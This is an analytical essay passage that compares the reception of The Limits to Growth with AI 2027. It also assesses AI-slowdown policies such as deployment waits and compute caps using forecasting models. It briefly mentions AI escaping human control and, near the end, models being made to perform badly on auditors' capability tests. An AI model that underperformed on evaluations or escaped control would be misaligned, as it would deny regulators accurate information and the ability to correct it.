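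The claim spread partly because it seemed to fit events. Bardi suggests that many people took the 1970s oil crisis for the predicted catastrophe, then took the fall in oil prices as proof that the book had been wrong. By 1992 the Cato Institute was writing that the book had predicted modern society would perish by the 1980s. The Wilson Quarterly's *Revisiting an Alarmist Classic* reports that twenty years later the political scientist Bjørn Lomborg was still dismissing the book, saying that its predictions of exhausted oil, gas and copper had proved false.

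Donella Meadows answered such critics in a 1995 column, posted online in 2012. She had once asked Gregg Easterbrook, a journalist who repeated the claim, how to stop it from spreading. He explained that journalists looked up earlier articles in a database, so each repetition added an entry for the next journalist to find, which is a reinforcing loop. His only advice was to get a correction into the same database. He later wrote in a book that *The Limits to Growth* had projected that petroleum would run out by the 1990s.

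### An exploratory model presented as a forecast

Donella Meadows argued that the book contained only "if, then" statements and that its critics had not looked them up. Edmonds and Gershenson argue that World3's authors presented an exploratory model as if it were predictive, and that critics then attacked it as a predictive model. In their view, World3 illustrated what its authors already believed about feedback and delay, and it could show some possible futures but not which would happen. They call the loss of reputation that followed "somewhat unfair", because the alternatives were no more valid, but they think a lack of humility brought it on.

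World3 has been contrasted with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation, in which black and white counters on a grid move if too few of their neighbours are the same colour. Even a mild preference for similar neighbours produces strong segregation. Schelling showed, without data on any city, that segregation doesn't have to come from strong prejudice. World3 could have supported a similarly modest claim, that growth with delays can overshoot a limit even if everyone behaves as usual. That claim doesn't depend on an accurate estimate of oil reserves, but it would hardly have justified an urgent change of course.

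Critics did ignore plain caveats about the exhaustion dates, but that defence is much weaker for the book's main conclusion. The book uses the language of forecasts, such as "most probable" and "certainly", and American Scientist found it "full of blunt statements about the future" despite its disclaimers. Admirers also read it as a forecast. Jacobs and Likaj (2022) wrote that its authors used computer models "to forecast an uncontrollable collapse" if existing patterns continued, and The Club of Rome's *How to change the paradigm* (2023) calls the conclusions "prophetic". Edmonds and Gershenson's diagnosis therefore explains the reception better than careless reading alone.

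### A scenario that aimed to predict

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI 2027* that their "goal is predictive accuracy." They added that the scenario was not a recommendation and showed only one of many possible futures. Readers were therefore right to treat it as a prediction, but the dates in the story make that prediction seem more definite than it was.

A detailed story is much less likely than any of its parts. For example, if a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only an 11% chance of happening (0.8^10). The scenario can still be the most likely of all the stories its authors could have written.

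The 2027 date caused more trouble. In a note added on 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their *modal* year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the single most likely one, and that their *medians*, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. The mode and median differ when a forecaster thinks AGI could arrive very late but can't arrive in the past.

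| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 14% | 40% |
| 2029 | 11% | 51% |
| 2030 to 2035 | 24% | 75% |
| Later or never | 25% | 100% |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. This forecaster could honestly name 2027 as the most likely year while believing there was a 74% chance that AI would arrive later or never.

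The difference became important when the group replaced its model. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead objected that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode with new medians. For example, Lifland's median for the automation of coding had moved from 2030 to early 2032, a delay of about two years, but comparing the new date with 2027 would give a delay of about five.

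The newspapers had also treated the results on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although they came from Lifland's parameters. AI Futures Project complained of "substantial errors" and cited a Guardian headline saying an expert "delays timeline" for humanity's possible destruction. But the forecasters admitted that they had not reported their old medians or new mode very prominently, and they changed the website to show Kokotajlo's parameters first. If a group puts its most likely year in a title, readers will probably remember that year and not the distribution around it.

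In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues made all their forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. This is close to the assumption behind World3's standard run, that nobody changes course. Lifland and colleagues had recently published a separate scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, about what they thought should happen instead. Rodriguez and Cox describe its main event as a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. Separating the forecast from the recommendation makes each clearer, but the forecasters still need to say in advance what would count as a deliberate slowdown.

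### How officials and journalists used AI 2027

Over a million people read the scenario in its first few weeks, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*. Journalists and commentators used it both as a forecast and as a story to think with. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for the New York Times, which headlined the conversation "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". On the podcast of Lawfare, a law and national security publication, Kevin Frazier called the scenario a "hypothetical narrative" and referred to its "bold predictions" in the next sentence.

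The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio recommended AI 2027 for a purpose closer to World3's. He wrote in an endorsement printed with the scenario that nobody has a crystal ball, but that such writing can help people notice important questions. Lifland gave a similar motive in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), saying that he and his colleagues had not found good scenarios that followed events all the way through. A scenario can serve either purpose well even if its dates are wrong.

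Its best-known reader in government is Vice President JD Vance, who told Douthat in a later interview that he had read it. SE Gyges argues in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* that people broadly read the scenario as a recommendation, despite its disclaimer, and as a warning about competition with China rather than unsafe AI. Vance did worry that a pause might help China. Others found the interview encouraging because he had at least discussed a pause as a response to AI escaping human control. The interview shows that the scenario reached a senior official, but not that it changed a policy.

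### Warnings that change what happens

A warning about society, unlike the forecast of an eclipse, may lead people to prevent the event. Hecox notes that Forrester's world model made no allowance for changes in people's values once they recognised the danger. World3 also omits this, so neither model includes the effect of its own publication.

It is a mistake to score a warning only by whether the event happened, because acting on the warning can prevent the event. Suppose people give a warning a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, disaster follows 90% of the time when they ignore it and 20% of the time when they act on it. If it is wrong, disaster happens 5% of the time whether or not they act. When no disaster occurs, the chance that the warning was right should fall to about 10% if people ignored it, but only to about 46% if they acted.

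People eventually heeded the warning that the ozone layer was thinning. According to Donella Meadows, the world took 15 years to believe the scientists and another 15 to stop making the chemicals responsible. The absence of a worse disaster would therefore be weak evidence against the scientists. A better test is whether the chemicals destroy ozone as the scientists said, which researchers can measure whatever governments do.

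World3's defenders can't rely much on this argument. The world hasn't adopted the policies of the stabilized world scenario, so they can't explain why collapse hasn't happened yet.

A warning can also make its own prediction come true. If officials read *AI 2027* mainly as evidence that China might win, they may speed up American development, which would make the scenario's early dates more likely. An accurate date would then be weaker evidence that the forecasters had understood the causes.

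Forecasters can reduce the problem by publishing how much they expect each measure to delay events. Lifland, for example, published an estimate that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay them by about two months. If governments imposed the wait and automation came three years later than forecast, the wait could account for only a small part of the error by that estimate.

### Whether a flawed model is better than none

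The critic titotal, who had found serious faults in the time-horizon curve behind *AI 2027*, also objected to popularising such forecasts. He had seen people make major life decisions based on what he considered a shoddy toy model. He advised them to choose plans robust to extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that would backfire badly if AI developed differently.

One reader who accepted the technical criticism replied that doing nothing is also a bet. Someone who stays in the same job because AI seems far away is also relying on a model, though an unwritten one. Meadows and colleagues had defended World3 in the same way. The reader added that most people were reacting too little to AI, and that the reported life changes, such as saving less or postponing children, were reasonable precautions. Waiting for a better model is also risky, because it might arrive too late to be useful.

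This reply is convincing for precautions that take few resources. If preparing for early AI takes 1 unit of resources and saves 20 when AI does arrive early, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of early arrival exceeds 5%. A person doesn't need *AI 2027* to believe that, and preparing is worthwhile whether the chance is 15% or 50%.

The model's accuracy matters more when the best plans for early and late AI conflict. The reader gave the example of careers in AI governance, where early AI would favour taking a government job now and late AI would favour spending years building expertise. Suppose the job is worth 10 if AI comes early and 2 if it comes late, while expertise is worth 3 and 8. The job is then better only if the chance of early AI is above about 46%. A flawed model that raises someone's estimate from 30% to 60% would change their decision, possibly for the worse. The reader concluded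 that robust plans might not exist in such cases, so even rough evidence is valuable, but that evidence helps only if it is better than what the person would otherwise have used.

Edmonds and Gershenson make a similar point about officials who ask for a prediction "however rough". They argue that anyone who truly wanted that would accept a random number from a complicated program. They mention simple alternatives, such as assuming that nothing will change or that the last outcome will repeat. For AI, the natural comparison is a forecast that current trends will continue. *AI 2027* proved more accurate than most forecasts of its time, which is a good reason to take its authors seriously. Its accuracy doesn't vindicate the disputed curve, because a forecaster could have expected rapid progress without that curve.

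## Choosing policies with a model that cannot be validated

Governments may have to decide how to slow AI research before anyone can test the models that predict what a slowdown would do. Dario Amodei's proposal of November 2026, for example, would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable AI model could help improve later models, and the text that Lifland quotes would let a qualified agency extend the wait substantially. Modellers in other fields have faced such decisions for decades and have developed several ways to use a model that nobody can prove right.

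### Confidence without proof

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, meaning show that it is true. Proof is possible in a closed system such as arithmetic, where the definitions settle everything. Water moving through rock is an open system, in which hydrologists measure the rock at a few boreholes, estimate its properties in between and make assumptions about future rainfall. If their forecast fails, any of these estimates or assumptions may be wrong. A forecast can also succeed because two errors cancelled out, as the errors in births and deaths did in World3's standard run, and a quite different model might have done equally well. A match therefore gives a model only partial support. Oreskes and colleagues advised using models to challenge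 existing ideas and to find out what most needs further study.

Their argument applies at least as strongly to an AI race, where companies can read a forecast and change their plans. But it doesn't help anyone choose between models, because by its standard a weather model is no more verifiable than a model of the year 2100. Meteorologists trust weather models because they can check the forecasts against the weather every day.

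Forrester and Senge had proposed a more practical standard in *Tests for Building Confidence in System Dynamics Models* (1980). They asked modellers to put a model through many different tests, gaining confidence with each one it passes, rather than try to prove it correct. Some tests check the model's structure. For example, every parameter should correspond to something real. The recalibrated World3 fails this test because its labour participation fraction is 1.02, and a real one cannot exceed 1. The equations should also give sensible results under extreme conditions. In a model of Amodei's rule, for example, an endless wait should slow research but not stop it, because people and older AI models would carry on.

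Other tests concern the model's behaviour, such as whether it reproduces a known pattern or reveals one its builders had overlooked. The last group concerns policy. Modellers check whether their advice changes when they vary the assumptions within a plausible range, and whether the real system responds as predicted once somebody adopts the policy. That last check is the most informative, but it comes too late for the original decision. Two models can pass the same tests and still give opposite advice, and the tests have no pass mark, so the builders of a model usually decide for themselves how much confidence to place in it.

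### Who leads after a wait

If the leading AI developer is four months ahead of its closest rival and stops advancing for three months while the rival keeps its pace, its lead falls to one month.

But the rival may depend on the leader. It can study the leader's products, hire its staff and copy its methods, and all of this gets harder as there is less left to copy. Suppose the rival closes a quarter of the gap G per month:

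dG/dt = −0.25 × G, so G(t) = 4 × e^(−0.25t)

After three months, about 1.9 months of the lead remain. If both developers wait, the lead stays at four months.

| Length of wait | Rival keeps its own pace | Rival learns from the leader | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 6 months | −2.0 | 0.9 | 4.0 |

A negative number means the rival is ahead, so who leads after a six-month wait depends on the model's structure. Real rivals probably both copy and do their own research. If copying and research each account for half of the rival's progress at the start, a three-month wait leaves a lead of 1.5 months, and a six-month wait puts the rival slightly ahead.

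Data from before the wait can't show which structure is right. While the leader is advancing, a rival that learns a quarter of a four-month gap each month also advances one month per month, so both structures produce a steady four-month lead. Even after the first month of waiting, the lead is 3.0 months over a rival with its own pace and 3.1 over one that only learns. The structures also differ after the leader restarts. A rival with its own pace keeps what it has gained, but one that only learns falls behind again, and six months after a three-month wait the lead over it is back to about 3.5 months.

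The example exaggerates how much the leader would lose under Amodei's rule, because the leader could continue its research with older AI models. An American law would make the leader's American rivals wait too, but Chinese companies could carry on. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that such a law would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. This is the structure in which the rival learns from the leader. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argues that the real American advantage is about nine times as much computing power, not a few months' lead. If so, a model that tracks only the lead in months leaves out the most important stock.

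AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that slowing AI leads to faster progress later if the policy ends suddenly and developers can largely catch up to where they would have been. A leader that kept buying chips while the policy was in force might then recover some of its lost months.

None of these calculations includes how much waiting improves safety. In Gan's model, three months of safety research reduce the danger at later stages by 23%, or by only 12% if safety researchers learn half as fast. So a government could know exactly how the rival would respond and still not know whether waiting was worthwhile.

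### Policies that work in several futures

Bankes (1993), in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, suggested a different way to use an unproven model. The analyst runs many versions with different assumptions, instead of putting everything known into one model and treating it as a substitute for the real world. Each run shows what would follow if its assumptions were true. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed this into a method now called *robust decision making*. The analyst tries several policies in a wide range of futures, looks for the conditions in which each policy fails, and revises the policies to deal with those conditions. The goal is a policy that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

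A common measure is *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done. In the example, if each month of lead is worth 1 and the safety gained from a month of waiting is worth 0.8, a three-month wait gains 2.4 in safety and loses either 3 or 2.1 in lead.

| Leader's choice | Rival keeps its own pace | Rival learns from the leader | Largest regret |
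|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 3 months alone | −0.6 | +0.3 | 1.4 |
| 6 months alone | −1.2 | +1.7 | 1.2 |

The six-month wait has the smallest maximum regret if a month of waiting is worth 0.8. By the same rule, not waiting is best if a month is worth less than about 0.70, a three-month wait is best between 0.70 and 0.78, and a six-month wait is best above that. Nobody can measure the safety gained from a month of waiting that precisely, so the method shows which unknown is crucial but doesn't settle the decision.

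It more firmly supports waiting jointly rather than alone for the same time, because a joint wait preserves the lead in both structures. A joint wait is also better than not waiting if the added safety outweighs the loss from delaying AI's benefits. A government could therefore try to get rivals to wait with it without first finding out how they would respond if it waited alone.

Robust decision making can test only the policies and futures that somebody has thought of. The analyst must also decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and one extreme future can change the maximum regret. In the Dutch simulations of a race for autonomous weapons, for example, many of the races involved implausible levels of defence spending. Simulating thousands of futures also doesn't help if the same equation is wrong in all of them.

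Some advice on AI already follows this approach without calculating regret. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) reports that the research organisation RAND recommends that the United States keep its options open because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. RAND's proposals include technology to verify possible agreements and ways to monitor computing power. These would be useful for a joint wait but don't commit anyone to it.

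### Auditing the assumptions

*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) argues that testing a model's sensitivity to its inputs is not enough when the model supports a policy. It proposes *sensitivity auditing*, which also examines where the inputs came from, whether the model answers the right question and whether someone is using it mainly to persuade. It recommends that modellers look for hidden assumptions, publish their work, avoid more precision than the evidence allows and vary all the uncertain inputs together, not one at a time. It also recommends that people from other disciplines and people the policy affects take part in the audit.

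Their best example is a Dutch study of overhead power lines. The government asked a public health institute how many cases of childhood leukaemia the lines would cause if the statistical association between the two was causal. The institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 additional cases a year, compared with a national total of 110. Other researchers later identified 35 assumptions behind this figure. They held a workshop, which included experts from the institute, to rank the assumptions by influence and judge how well the evidence supported them. The most influential assumptions had the weakest support, and the most problematic ones were hidden in numbers the institute had taken from other disciplines.

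Models of the AI race have a similar problem. Gan's model of a race between three labs uses risk figures that AI Futures Project gave only "for the sake of example". Gan clearly labels these figures as judgements, but someone who reads only the result, that a common rule would stretch the takeoff to 69 months, could easily mistake it for an estimate based on data.

Auditors can miss important assumptions, and Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge that it is usually impossible to prove that they have found them all. Auditing also doesn't establish when a model is good enough to use. An opponent of waiting periods can always find another weak assumption in a model that supports such periods. A fair audit would have to examine the opponent's reasoning just as closely, even if it contains no equations.

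### Simulated limits on AI research

AI Futures Project uses its AI Futures Model to compare two main kinds of limit. A *compute cap* limits how much of its computing power a company may use to make AI more capable. A *deployment lag* lets companies use only older AI models for AI research. Amodei's waiting period is a short lag, and the group has proposed one of nine months.

To simulate a strict compute limit, the group assumes that once AI can fully automate coding, companies must use 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. That leaves 5% for capabilities research. The group also assumes that the safety research advances capabilities as much as using another 5% of computing power for capabilities research would.

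The table below gives some estimates for other limits. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Lifland, Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Model. The compute cap figure is a rough estimate from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Limit | Milestone | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
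| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| Cap of 15% from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Gould and Bostock explain that a wait has a limited effect because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. They estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about four months, whereas Amodei had hoped that slowing down could gain "an extra year or two".

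These results assume that companies obey the rule and that someone can define it. Lifland's run applies the wait to every small improvement, which he calls generous. In practice, a developer might argue that a new model isn't different enough to count. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) shows how many choices such a rule involves. In its version, the wait starts when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, and the developer may keep training the model during the wait. A 60-day wait that also blocked further training would cause a longer delay.

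A compute cap requires auditors to distinguish capabilities research from everything else, and Larsen and Dean acknowledge that many cases are borderline. They propose that companies log all their computing work and let an independent auditor verify a public summary. Without such checks, a company could hide part of its research, and the simulated delay would be longer than the real one.

The ranking of the two limits depends on what drives AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple rival model in which better algorithms come only from computing power spent on experiments. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks AI can complete. AI researchers don't appear in this model, so in it a rule about which AI may help with research would cause no delay. The model also assumes that software cannot improve itself explosively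 without more computing power.

An equation that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from Ryan Greenblatt includes both inputs:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Cutting compute by three quarters slows software progress by 46% (0.25^0.45 = 0.54). If a waiting period makes research labour a quarter less productive, progress slows by only 15% (0.75^0.55 = 0.85). Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of Anthropic's recent acceleration falls from METR's figure of 80% to less than half after accounting for extra research compute, which strengthens the case for limiting compute.

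AI Futures Project found that a nine-month deployment lag allows faster progress than its compute caps while AI is weaker, and slower progress once AI is stronger. The group thinks extra time is more valuable later, when AI is more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) tentatively rate caps as equal to lags or slightly better, and would prefer to combine them.

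Changing one assumption in the model can matter more than any of the waiting periods. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a promising test result will be useful in the real world. Such judgement is harder to train than skills with quick, clear feedback. The change delays the date when AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029. Comparing runs with and without a policy removes only some of this error, because the effect of a lag also depends on how strongly AI speeds up research. AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage, because a lag has larger effects if takeoff is fast, and people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly should expect the rule to have little downside.

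Governments could also rely less on forecasts by adjusting the limits as they go. AI Futures Project recommends that auditors measure the abilities of companies' internal models, so that regulators can tighten or relax the compute shares. An initial error of several months in the forecast would then matter less. But auditors and regulators would have to act faster than AI progresses, and companies might make their models perform badly on the tests.

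### Simple arguments and expert judgement

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejects the proposal without a simulation. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. The driver needs to stop, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is like slowing to 85. This argument doesn't depend on an exact date for superintelligence or on how quickly AI learns to judge research. It is still a model, though, in which the cliff is close and stopping is safe. It also leaves out rivals, which are one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a halt. But a reader can spot this omission at once, whereas finding one in a model with dozens of parameters may take an expert weeks.

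Simple arithmetic can replace some of the simulations. Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposal with a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. A cap of 15% leaves that research with less than a quarter of the computing power it had. If the company's total computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the research regains its original amount in just over a year. The company also makes some progress in the meantime, so the cap can delay it by at most about that long. This agrees with Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year. The doubling time matters most, because the limit would be about two years if computing power doubled only once a year.

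The simulation adds more for waiting periods. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models would follow once AI starts to improve itself. If research stopped completely during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, and six of 60 days would add almost a year. So 14-day waits can't add a year or two, but 60-day waits might come close. The simulation suggests that they wouldn't. It gives a delay of 126 days, because the previous model is nearly as useful for research as the new one, which people can check without the simulation.

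Expert judgement can include possibilities that are hard to put into equations. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* uses research and expert judgement to describe five possible futures, based on major uncertainties such as how fast AI will improve and how concentrated its development will be. The scenarios leave out new British policies so that officials can test policies against them. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) also uses expert consultation to develop five scenarios for decisions under deep uncertainty. Such scenarios can show that a policy would fail if, say, many companies had access to advanced AI, but not whether a wait should last 60 days or nine months.

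Some measures are useful under many assumptions, so the case for them is convincing without a simulation. The think tank IFP selected 23 preparatory policies, and one of its criteria was that they have benefits even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. One of its aims is more transparency about automated research. Larsen and Dean similarly argue that verified reports on computing power would help almost any plan to slow AI. It is harder to choose between a 60-day wait, a nine-month lag and a compute cap without a simulation, because that choice depends on how large their effects are.

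When choosing a policy, it is better to use several related models, each with different simplifications, as Edmonds and Gershenson suggest, than to rely on one. In some of the models considered here, a waiting period delays AI by months, while in others it causes no delay, mainly because the models make different assumptions about how much AI contributes to research. Anthropic could help to settle how large that contribution is by measuring, during its 14-day waits, how much less its researchers accomplish with the previous model than with the new one. Two weeks may be too short to measure the effect on finished research, but even a rough result would test the assumption that the simulated delays depend on.
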